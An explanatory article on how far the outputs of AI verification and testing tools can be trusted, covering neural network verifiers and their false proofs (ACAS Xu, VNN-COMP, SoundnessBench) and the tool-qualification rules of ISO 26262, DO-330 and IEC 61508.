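# The quality of tools that verify and test AI systems: trustworthiness, scalability, interoperability and usability

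## What these tools do and how they can mislead

Tools that verify and test AI systems produce evidence about how those systems behave. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do on a new input. So an engineer who needs to know whether a network will steer an aircraft safely runs a tool that returns a proof, a failing input, a percentage or a score. The engineer then uses that output to argue that the system is safe. If the output is wrong, the argument fails, often with no visible sign.

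ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international specification that went back to its committee in October 2025, divides the field into formal methods, simulation and evaluation, all of which complement ordinary testing. The tools are easier to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

### The collision-avoidance example

Much of the research on proving properties of neural networks relies on one small example, an aircraft system called ACAS Xu. It takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

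Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks to run. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and every neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

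These networks are tiny, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, but *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes them as the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. The usual benchmark, described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 questions.

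Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance logic used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations is enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a bad advisory can occur between any two tested points.

### Verifiers and falsifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to close that gap by proving a property for every input in a region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the problem in one line:

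for all *x* in *C*, *h*(*x*) > 0

Here *C* is the region of inputs and *h* is a number computed from the network's outputs that is positive only when the behaviour is acceptable. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. *C* is then the set of such encounters within stated limits on distance, angle and speed, and *h* can be the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so if *h* is positive, it does not choose "clear of conflict".

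Local robustness, the property that a network's decision stays the same for all small changes to one given input, can be written in the same form. For a reference input and a radius ε, *C* is the set of inputs that differ from the reference by at most ε in each coordinate, and *h* is the margin by which the chosen advisory beats the next best one. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of that one point. Zhou and colleagues require the network to give the correct label throughout the region, while Katz and colleagues require only the label it gives at the reference point, so under the Katz definition a network can be robust even if that label is wrong.

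A verifier takes in a network as a file in the common ONNX format, a property written in a language called VNN-LIB, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists the possible results in the field's yearly contest: the tool proves the property, returns a counterexample (a specific input on which the property fails), reports "unknown", or runs out of time. Newcomers can misread the result because a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, not the property. The answer "unsat" means that no input fits that description, so the property holds.

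A verification tool can give two definite answers, "proved" or a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network and looking at the output. The user has no comparably easy way to check "proved", because it covers infinitely many inputs.

A falsifier takes in the same network and property but only searches for a counterexample. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes one such tool, DNNF. It rewrites a property as a robustness problem and then runs adversarial attacks, searches that nudge an input step by step towards a wrong output. Finding a counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but a failed search doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

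Some falsifiers also report that no violation exists, without proving it. SobolBox, an entrant in 2026, samples a network's inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "unsat" when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but a results file doesn't distinguish them from a verifier's proof.

### Coverage meters, simulators, harnesses and toolkits

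Most AI systems are too large or too loosely specified for proof, so their developers test them instead. A test generator starts from a set of seed inputs, alters them to make new ones, and keeps those that raise a coverage figure. The simplest is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test has switched on. The generator stops when it reaches a target figure or runs out of computing budget, then outputs the tests, any failures, and the coverage percentage. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, state the underlying assumption that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding errors. If that is false for some coverage measure, a rising percentage still looks like progress even though the tests are no more likely to find errors. Testing also requires knowing the right output for each new input. For ACAS Xu the old lookup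 table can supply it, but for most networks people have to label the examples, which is slow and expensive.

A simulator takes the system, a model of its surroundings and a scenario, and returns a record of what happened. The ISO/IEC draft recommends simulation for machines such as self-driving cars, because testing dangerous situations on real roads would itself be dangerous. The simulator can treat the AI component as a black box, so the component's size matters less than it does for a verifier. A run without failures is evidence about the real world only to the extent that the simulated sensors, weather and traffic resemble the real ones.

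For language models the usual tool is an evaluation harness, software that runs a model on a set of tasks, records what it does and computes scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. Each attempt at a task is a trial, the full record of a trial is its transcript, and the state of the world afterwards is the outcome. A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, decides whether the attempt passes. If an agent says in its last message that it has booked a flight, a grader that reads only the transcript will pass the attempt, even though a check of the airline's database might find no reservation.

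The score also depends on how the harness combines the results of repeated trials. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one may badly misjudge the agent's reliability.

Fairness and explanation toolkits give the least definite results of these tools. A fairness toolkit takes in a model's decisions and a dataset that records which group each person belongs to, and returns measures of how differently the model treats the groups. An explanation toolkit takes in a model and an input, and returns a ranking of the features that most affected the output. The ISO/IEC draft lists two well-known explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features, while LIME fits a simple model to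 the complicated model's behaviour near a single input. Neither kind of toolkit returns a pass or a fail, so users have to judge the results themselves, and much of the risk is that they will misinterpret them.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no.

A toy network shows why a tool might have one without the other. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, *x*), a second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. This sum equals the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5.

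Many verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits layer by layer. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to settle the question, so a verifier that stops there must answer "unknown" about a property that holds. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound splits a problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one. Here, splitting the input range at zero is enough, because on either half one neuron stays at 0 and the sum cannot exceed 1. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of neurons on and off, so the splitting can in principle always finish. On these grounds, the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that its bounds are sound and that it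 is complete for ReLU networks, giving a true or false answer "given enough time". That time can be very long, because with 300 neurons, as in one ACAS Xu network, the worst case is 2^300 combinations.

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a search for counterexamples becomes complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a tool confirms every property that holds, but it also approves every faulty network whose fault it misses.

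### False passes and false alarms

The usual terms for a tool's errors are confusing. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, explains soundness as "No False Positives", while *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, links a lack of soundness to false negatives. These uses are compatible because a "positive" is a certified property in the first paper and a reported bug in the second. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* sensibly advises giving up these terms for program analysis.

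A false pass is a result that approves a system that has the fault being checked for. A false alarm reports a fault that does not exist. A verifier gives a false pass, called a false proof, when it reports that a property holds even though a counterexample exists. A harness gives a false pass when its grader accepts a bad answer, and a false alarm when the grader rejects a good one. Anthropic describes a false alarm in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and served the customer better than the task's designers had foreseen, but failed the test as written.

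For safety evidence, a false pass is much worse than a false alarm. People investigate an alarm, and if it came with a counterexample, running the network once on that input will expose the mistake, whereas after a pass they stop looking. Tool qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool can be relied on for a stated use in a safety-critical project, addresses the same concern. The verification competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one of either kind, so a tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. This is a sensible incentive for a contest, but an aircraft would need a far stricter standard.

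False alarms stop people from using a tool at all. Meyer's rule is that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because users enjoy the first real bug it finds, then get many irrelevant warnings and give up. A team that gets "unknown" for most of its questions will probably lose patience just as fast, even though "unknown" is not an error.

What kind of error a mistake counts as depends on what the tool is used for. Meyer's example is an analyser that wrongly marks working code as unreachable. In a style checker, this is a false alarm that wastes a minute of a programmer's time, but in an optimising compiler it deletes code that the program needs.

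### Errors in the method and errors in the program

A false pass can come from the method or from the program that implements it. SobolBox's "unsat" answers come from its method, and even a flawless implementation would produce them, because sampling cannot rule out counterexamples between the sampled points. Fixing this requires a different method or a weaker claim.

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex for ACAS Xu and proved that its method is sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses rounded floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its table of equations when the error passes one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness".

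Besides rounding errors, verifiers can have ordinary bugs. These can cause false alarms, as when a late bug in Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, made it return invalid counterexamples. They can also cause false proofs, and Zhou and colleagues have exposed such bugs in leading verifiers. Proving that an algorithm is correct therefore does not show that the software implementing it is correct.

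### Four properties of a good tool

Users first need a tool to be correct, but they need more than that. Its trustworthiness, scalability, interoperability and usability all matter, and each can be measured.

| Property | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Are its answers right? | Run it on problems with known answers and count the false passes and false alarms |
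| Scalability | Does it finish on systems of real size? | Count the problems it settles within a time limit as the systems grow |
| Interoperability | Does it exchange models and results with other tools? | Give the same files to several tools and count how many read them, and read them alike |
| Usability | Do people get correct conclusions from it? | Show users its output and count how many correctly state what it establishes |

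Improving one of these properties can worsen another. Exact arithmetic would make Reluplex more trustworthy but much slower. Looser bounds let a verifier handle larger networks but leave the user with more "unknown" answers. Xie and colleagues describe much the same trade-off in bug-finding tools, between missed errors, computation and the user's time. They expect people to give up speed and convenience for soundness only where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

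## How safety standards decide how much to trust a tool

Safety standards set out procedures for deciding how thoroughly a project should check a tool. The standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment all require more evidence that a tool works correctly the more damage its errors could do and the less likely anything else is to catch them.

A tool can harm a product by introducing an error, as a faulty compiler does, or by missing an existing one, as a verifier does when it gives a false proof. A team that thoroughly checks every output does not need to trust the tool. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes qualification as the substitute for that checking, in which the team examines the tool itself instead of verifying each output.

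### Cars: ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, contains the rules for software tools. A project team makes two judgements about each tool and looks up the result in a table.

A project first judges the tool's impact. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, it may choose TI1 only if it can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise, the impact is TI2. The project then judges tool error detection, which is its confidence that something would prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. Together, the two judgements determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

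| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification if it is classified as TCL2 or TCL3, but not if it is TCL1. Vendors sometimes advertise that a tool has "achieved TCL2", which Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls confusing and often misleading. A TCL classifies one use of a tool, so it isn't something a tool can achieve, and TCL2 is no better than TCL1.

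Much depends on the second judgement. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a compiler used in testing. If the compiler garbles the product's code, the tests will very likely produce wrong outputs and somebody will notice. If it garbles the code that runs the tests, a faulty product may pass. The process therefore catches only some of the compiler's errors.

Slotosch and colleagues applied this analysis to a real automotive development process with 37 tools and 136 distinct uses. Eleven tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3. Ten of them dropped to TCL1 after the team added low-effort checks, such as having a person inspect the log of compiler calls. The team, most of whom worked for a company that makes software for this kind of analysis, put the total work at 60 days, compared with 120 days to qualify the 12 tools that would have needed it under a quicker default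 classification. But the 60 days include the analysis of only 25 tools. At the team's own average of two days per tool, analysing all 37 and qualifying one would take 84 days, which is still less than 120.

For tools that remain at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four methods of qualification:

- confidence from earlier use of the tool
- an evaluation of the process by which its developers built it
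- validation, which means testing the tool against its requirements
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

The standard recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the TCL and the product's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Validation is among the highly recommended methods at ASIL D.

### Aircraft: DO-330

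Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers their tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the American regulator, the FAA, accepts both as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. The European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the FAA document as far as practicable.

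Airborne software has a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. DO-178C combines this level with one of three criteria to set a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* quotes the criteria. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error. Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing another verification or development process. Criterion 3 covers any other tool that could miss an error.

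| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

FAA's own table for converting older qualifications to the current scheme gives the same levels.

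The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the applicant uses it to skip. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant claims only that the code meets the standard. But DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and an applicant who uses the tool's results to skip another layer must meet criterion 2.

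The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 matters a great deal for tools that come from outside the project, because most of the additional evidence has to come from the tool's developers. At TQL-5, the user can write down what the tool has to do for this project, install it, and test that it does so without the developers' help. TQL-4 also calls for requirements that describe every function of the tool, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets those requirements.

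The table in the aviation scheme, unlike the automotive scheme, takes no account of whether another step would catch the tool's error. Slotosch and colleagues say this of the whole aviation scheme, but other parts of it do consider such checks. A tool needs no qualification if the project verifies its output. Pothon also describes an appendix to DO-330 under which an applicant may propose a lower qualification level because other activities would probably have found the same errors, if the certification authority agrees.

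### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its automotive version. IEC 61508 sorts software development tools into three classes. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor with no code generation, cannot contribute to the executable software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes directly or indirectly to the executable software.

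For T2 and T3 tools, the project must have documentation of what the tool does and must assess how far it relies on the tool. For a T3 tool, it also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented. Verification tools usually fall into T2. For example, the certificate for the testing tool TESSY covers the T2 requirements, according to Hitex's *TESSY tool qualification*. Slotosch and colleagues point out that this scheme classifies each tool in isolation. In their automotive case, extra checks elsewhere in the project moved ten tools to TCL1, but such checks would not change a tool's class under this scheme.

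### One verifier under all three schemes

Suppose a team has trained a small neural network that detects obstacles from radar data, and wants to use it in a car, an aircraft that taxis by itself and a driverless forklift. The team needs evidence that the network is locally robust around several thousand recorded situations. At first it runs a full set of tests on slightly altered inputs and uses a verifier as a supplement. After a year in which the two never disagree, the team proposes to drop the tests and rely on the verifier's proofs.

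In the car example, the verifier is TI2 throughout because it could fail to detect an error. While the team still runs the tests, it can argue that they would expose any error that a false proof hides. If an assessor accepts this with high confidence, the verifier is TD1 and TCL1, and needs no qualification. But tests only sample the inputs, so they may well miss a counterexample that the verifier wrongly rules out. TD2 and TCL2 therefore seem easier to defend. Once the team drops the tests, nothing later in the process would catch a false proof, so the verifier becomes TD3 and TCL3.

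In the aircraft, the supplementary verifier needs no qualification if the applicant claims no credit for it, because it has not replaced or automated any required process. If the applicant claims credit for the one check that the verifier automates, criterion 3 and TQL-5 apply. If the applicant uses the verifier's results to justify dropping the tests, criterion 2 applies, which requires TQL-4 for software at level A or B and TQL-5 for levels C and D. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes a nearly identical case, in which a proof tool's results justify eliminating certain tests.

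In the forklift example, the verifier is classed as T2 both before and after the change. Only the project's assessment of how much it relies on the tool reflects the change.

| Scheme | Verifier supplements the tests | Verifier replaces the tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 or TCL2 | TCL3 |
| DO-330, software level A or B | No qualification, or TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| DO-330, software level C or D | No qualification, or TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
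| IEC 61508 | T2 | T2 |

The team could bring the car's TCL back down by replacing the tests with a different check, such as a second verifier or a program that checks a certificate for each proof. For aircraft, Pothon suggests that two independent tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. The tools must not share code or libraries, which would rule out a pair of verifiers built on the same numerical solver. At least one tool must always be qualified, because unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used. This is his own opinion. An aviation software forum discussed the question, but its members could not agree, and the proposal for an official paper lapsed.

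### A model checker qualified at BMW

Published accounts of real tool qualifications are uncommon. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a highly automated BMW. The car has two redundant channels that can each steer and brake, and ordinary software with no neural network switches between them when something fails. The team checked a model of this switching software with NuSMV, an open-source model checker, which explores the states a design can reach and looks for any that break a rule.

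The logic consists of seven linked state machines with more than 6,000 possible combinations of states. Schmid and colleagues checked all 48 single failures in three and a half hours and all 2,256 ordered pairs of failures in seven days. They found one fault, which could make two operating modes active at the same time if the timing was unlucky while a communication bus was recovering.

Before they could use these results in a safety argument, they had to qualify the tool. They treated NuSMV and the small control program that fed it the failure cases as a single black box used only to detect violations. A missed violation was the critical error, because the fault would stay in the car. A false alarm would only waste time. They identified two ways to miss a violation: the check might never have run, or it might have used the wrong specifications.

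A project may use tools at tool confidence levels 2 and 3 (TCL2 and TCL3) once it has qualified them. Schmid and colleagues write that only level 1 is adequate for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this is wrong, and Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls a similar belief a common misconception. Schmid and colleagues in effect used qualification themselves, choosing validation as the method.

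They planted faults in the state machines, the communication links between them, and the table that lists the correct reaction to each combination of failures, then checked whether the tool reported a violation. They also altered the specifications. Reversing the required outcome should produce a violation, while reversing both the outcome and the condition that triggers it should produce none. Tests like these are valuable because a model checker shows no violations both when it finds nothing wrong and when it never ran.

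Schmid and colleagues tested only a subset of cases, which they considered sufficient. The tests are good evidence that the parts were connected properly and that the tool caught the kinds of fault planted to test it, but weak evidence that NuSMV itself has no rare bugs. They also limited the number of people who could operate the tool, to reduce mistakes, and independent reviewers confirmed that the work complied with the standard. In this project at least, acceptance did not require a proof that the tool was sound.

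### Why a qualification covers one use and one version

In the worked example, the verifier's code stayed the same, but the evidence it needed changed because the team began to rely on it for something else. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) states that a tool's qualification applies only to a specific application, and that the tool's user bears full responsibility for it. A vendor can supply a kit of requirements, test reports and instructions, but the user still has to show that the kit fits the project.

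Versions matter because new code can contain new bugs. Siemens warns customers about certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool, and calls that claim a falsehood. Pothon explains that under DO-330, a project may reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the tool is the same version, the required level is the same or lower, and the tool's data, operational requirements and environment have not changed. Even a new workstation requires an analysis of what the change affects, though the user can usually do this without the developer's help. For a neural network verifier, the environment would presumably include the numerical libraries and the graphics card driver.

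This is awkward for research software that changes every week. A team can freeze one version, but then it also keeps the bugs that later versions fix. DO-330 requires an analysis of the tool's known problems at every qualification level, so the longer a team stays on a frozen verifier, the more bug reports it has to read and account for.

The team could instead requalify often. Siemens says that it revalidates its tools regularly as it releases new versions, and a research group with a good automated test suite could do much the same. This is realistic at TQL-5, where most of the evidence comes from the user's own tests. At TQL-4, somebody also has to keep the requirements and design documents consistent with the code. DO-330 allows the user to produce what a supplier has not provided, but for a verifier that changes often, this could become a permanent job. The Forum for Aeronautical Software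 (FAS) also confirms that tools used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 need qualification themselves if nobody verifies their output.

A third option is to trust something that changes less often than the tool. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a project could qualify a small program that checks a model checker's proof certificates, instead of qualifying the model checker itself. They also examined obstacles to qualifying existing tools and worked through case studies.

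### Process evidence and product evidence

The methods these standards accept rely on either process evidence or product evidence, and engineers disagree about which deserves more weight. Process evidence concerns how people built the tool, and includes its requirements, reviews, design documents and audits. Product evidence concerns how the tool behaves, and includes test results, error counts and its record in service.

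One reason to use process evidence, meaning evidence of how a tool was developed, is that very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), ISO 26262's software requirements are based on the principle that developing software with enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard concentrates on that rigour rather than on measuring error rates. Suppose a team tests a verifier on problems that each have a known counterexample. To be 95% confident that it gives a false proof on fewer than one in 1,000 such problems, the team needs to test it on about 3,000 and find no false proofs. For one in a million, it needs about three million. Even then, the result applies only to problems like the ones tested, and a project's own network may be quite different.

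Siemens prefers validation, which tests the tool directly, to an audit of the developer's process. An audit can establish that a company has a good process, but not that anyone followed it. The Siemens article cites experience from an earlier job in quality engineering, where the main cause of product defects was people not following the process. Siemens is not neutral, because it sells tools that it qualifies through validation, but its objection to audits is fair. The objection is even stronger for academic verifiers, whose developers often have no formal process to audit.

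A mathematical proof that a verifier's method is sound is another kind of evidence and fits neither group well. The organisers of a seminar on qualifying such tools at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, wrote that users must have evidence of soundness, and that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well. An assessor who saw the soundness proof for Reluplex, the verifier built for ACAS Xu, but didn't know to ask about rounding errors could easily trust the tool too much.

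Service history comes from real use and is easy to collect, so it could help avoid the dispute, but a verifier's record is only as good as the other activities that check its results. Pothon describes how a user could qualify a tool at TQL-5, keep records, and later argue for TQL-4 because the other verification activities never found an error that the tool had missed. The team in the worked example had a year without disagreements, but its tests could have missed the same counterexamples as the verifier. If nobody independently checks the verifier's "proved" answers, even ten years of use may reveal very little about false proofs.

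DO-330 requires more evidence about a verifier when its results are used to justify dropping other checks. If those checks stay in place, TQL-5 requires little beyond evidence of how the verifier behaves in the project. If the proofs are used to justify removing tests from level A or B software, the standard also requires evidence of how the verifier was developed. A research group that wants its verifier to replace those tests would have to supply requirements and design documents that it has probably never written, even if the verifier performs well on benchmarks.

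## How verifiers come to report false proofs

A verifier that does well on benchmarks may still be unsound, because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest benchmark problems. If one tool reports a proof and every other tool runs out of time, that tool may be more capable than the others, or it may have a bug. A counterexample would prove the tool wrong, but a problem usually counts as hard only after the standard searches have failed to find one.

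The rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of neural network verifiers, can let false proofs stand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the organisers mark the other tool's "proved" as wrong. If no tool supplies one, they mark every "proved" as correct and award it 10 points. This is a fair way to settle disputes, but the scores then include proofs that nobody has refuted, some of which may be false.

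### Marabou and the vision transformers

The 2023 competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, proposed the benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the team started from a standard set of small photographs. It removed nearly every problem for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and every problem that a basic bounding method could easily prove. It kept 100 problems for each of two networks. This filtering leaves problems that separate strong verifiers from weak ones, but it also removes most of the problems on which anyone could expose a false proof.

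Marabou, a verifier from some of the researchers who built Reluplex, reported proofs for 100% of the benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues write that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

The same situation arose in 2026, when ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and no other tool more than 111. Nobody found a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues gave ACT full marks. The organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so α,β-CROWN got 61.5 when it would have got 100 without ACT's result. ACT may be better at transformers, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, including seven on a benchmark of distorted digits in which only eight problems have counterexamples.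 The competition results are not enough to tell whether its 200 proofs are correct.

One precaution is to leave some problems with counterexamples in a benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team did this in a set of 200 image-classification problems, where an attack had found counterexamples to about 18%. However, most verifiers run a quick attack of their own before they attempt a proof, and when it succeeds, they never run the code that might produce a false proof. In 2026, five tools each found 33 counterexamples in this set.

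### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to get past the attack that verifiers run first. They trained networks to be wrong at a few secret points and right almost everywhere nearby, so that attacks fail and the verifier has to attempt a proof. Because the networks are wrong at those points, any report that they have been proved correct in a region containing them is false.

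For each network, the researchers drew 20 random inputs and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. Each input is the center of a box of radius ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. In each of 10 boxes, they chose a secret point and gave it the wrong label. Every coordinate of that point differs from the input's by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point is close to a corner of the box. With 25 coordinates, a box has more than 33 million corners.

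Training then minimised the sum of two losses:

L = L_planted + L_attack

L_planted = the average of max(0, s_right − s_wrong + λ) over the 10 planted points

L_attack = the average of CE(f(x + δ), y) over all 20 inputs x and the stored attacks δ on each

In the first loss, s_right and s_wrong are the network's scores for the correct label and the planted wrong one. This loss falls to zero once s_wrong exceeds s_right by λ, set to 0.01, so training stops widening the gap. The second loss trains the network to resist attacks. In it, f is the network, y is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The stored attacks come from the most recent 300 rounds of training, which runs for 5,000 rounds in total.

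The two aims conflict, and both refinements were necessary. Zhou and colleagues tested them on four networks, with five training runs each. Without the cap on the margin, an average of at most 1.2 of the 10 planted points stayed hidden from attacks, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the cap. When they stored only the latest attack, or only the latest ten, none stayed hidden. The finished networks are wrong only in tiny regions. On two networks they measured, the nearest correctly classified input was on average less than 0.001 from the planted point.

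They then attacked every network much harder than during training, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. They discarded every planted point in a box where an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 points planted in 26 networks. The networks cover nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. The benchmark also includes the 260 boxes without a planted point, so that a developer cannot assume that every property is false.

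### The false proofs

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two branch-and-bound modes. Activation splitting divides a problem by whether a neuron is on or off, and input splitting divides the input region.

Three of the four verifiers gave false proofs. The paper reports percentages, which can mislead because one result of 100% is based on a single planted counterexample. The table gives the corresponding counts.

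| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN, activation / input splitting | NeuralSAT, activation / input splitting | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
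| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 29 |

Marabou 2023 gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 planted counterexamples in vision transformers, consistent with its failure in the competition. It also claimed to prove every transformer problem without a planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in its interaction with one part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no false proofs, though neither can handle the transformers.

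A verifier can score zero here because it is sound or because it never completes a proof on that kind of network. On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved nothing, even in the boxes without planted points. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved nothing on the tanh networks or the transformers. These verifiers' zero scores on those networks are therefore little evidence that they are sound.

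The plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks give better evidence. They contain 137 of the planted counterexamples, and no verifier gave a false proof. The verifiers could prove many of the ordinary problems on these networks. α,β-CROWN, for example, proved between 17.5% and 75% of them, depending on the design and the mode. But even if all 137 counterexamples were fair tests, this result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of false proofs on such problems is below about 2%.

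Zhou and colleagues also measured how bad a bug has to be before the benchmark exposes it. They introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. In one experiment, they made the input region and the bounds inside the network too narrow. The first false proof appeared only when they had cut the widths by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In the other, the verifiers skipped a random share of the subproblems that branch and bound created, and the first false proof appeared once they skipped 38% to 45% of them. Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that it is rather insensitive, since a verifier that ignored a third of its subproblems would have passed. This is probably because these verifiers often run out of time on such networks, so a mild bug still does not let them complete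 a proof.

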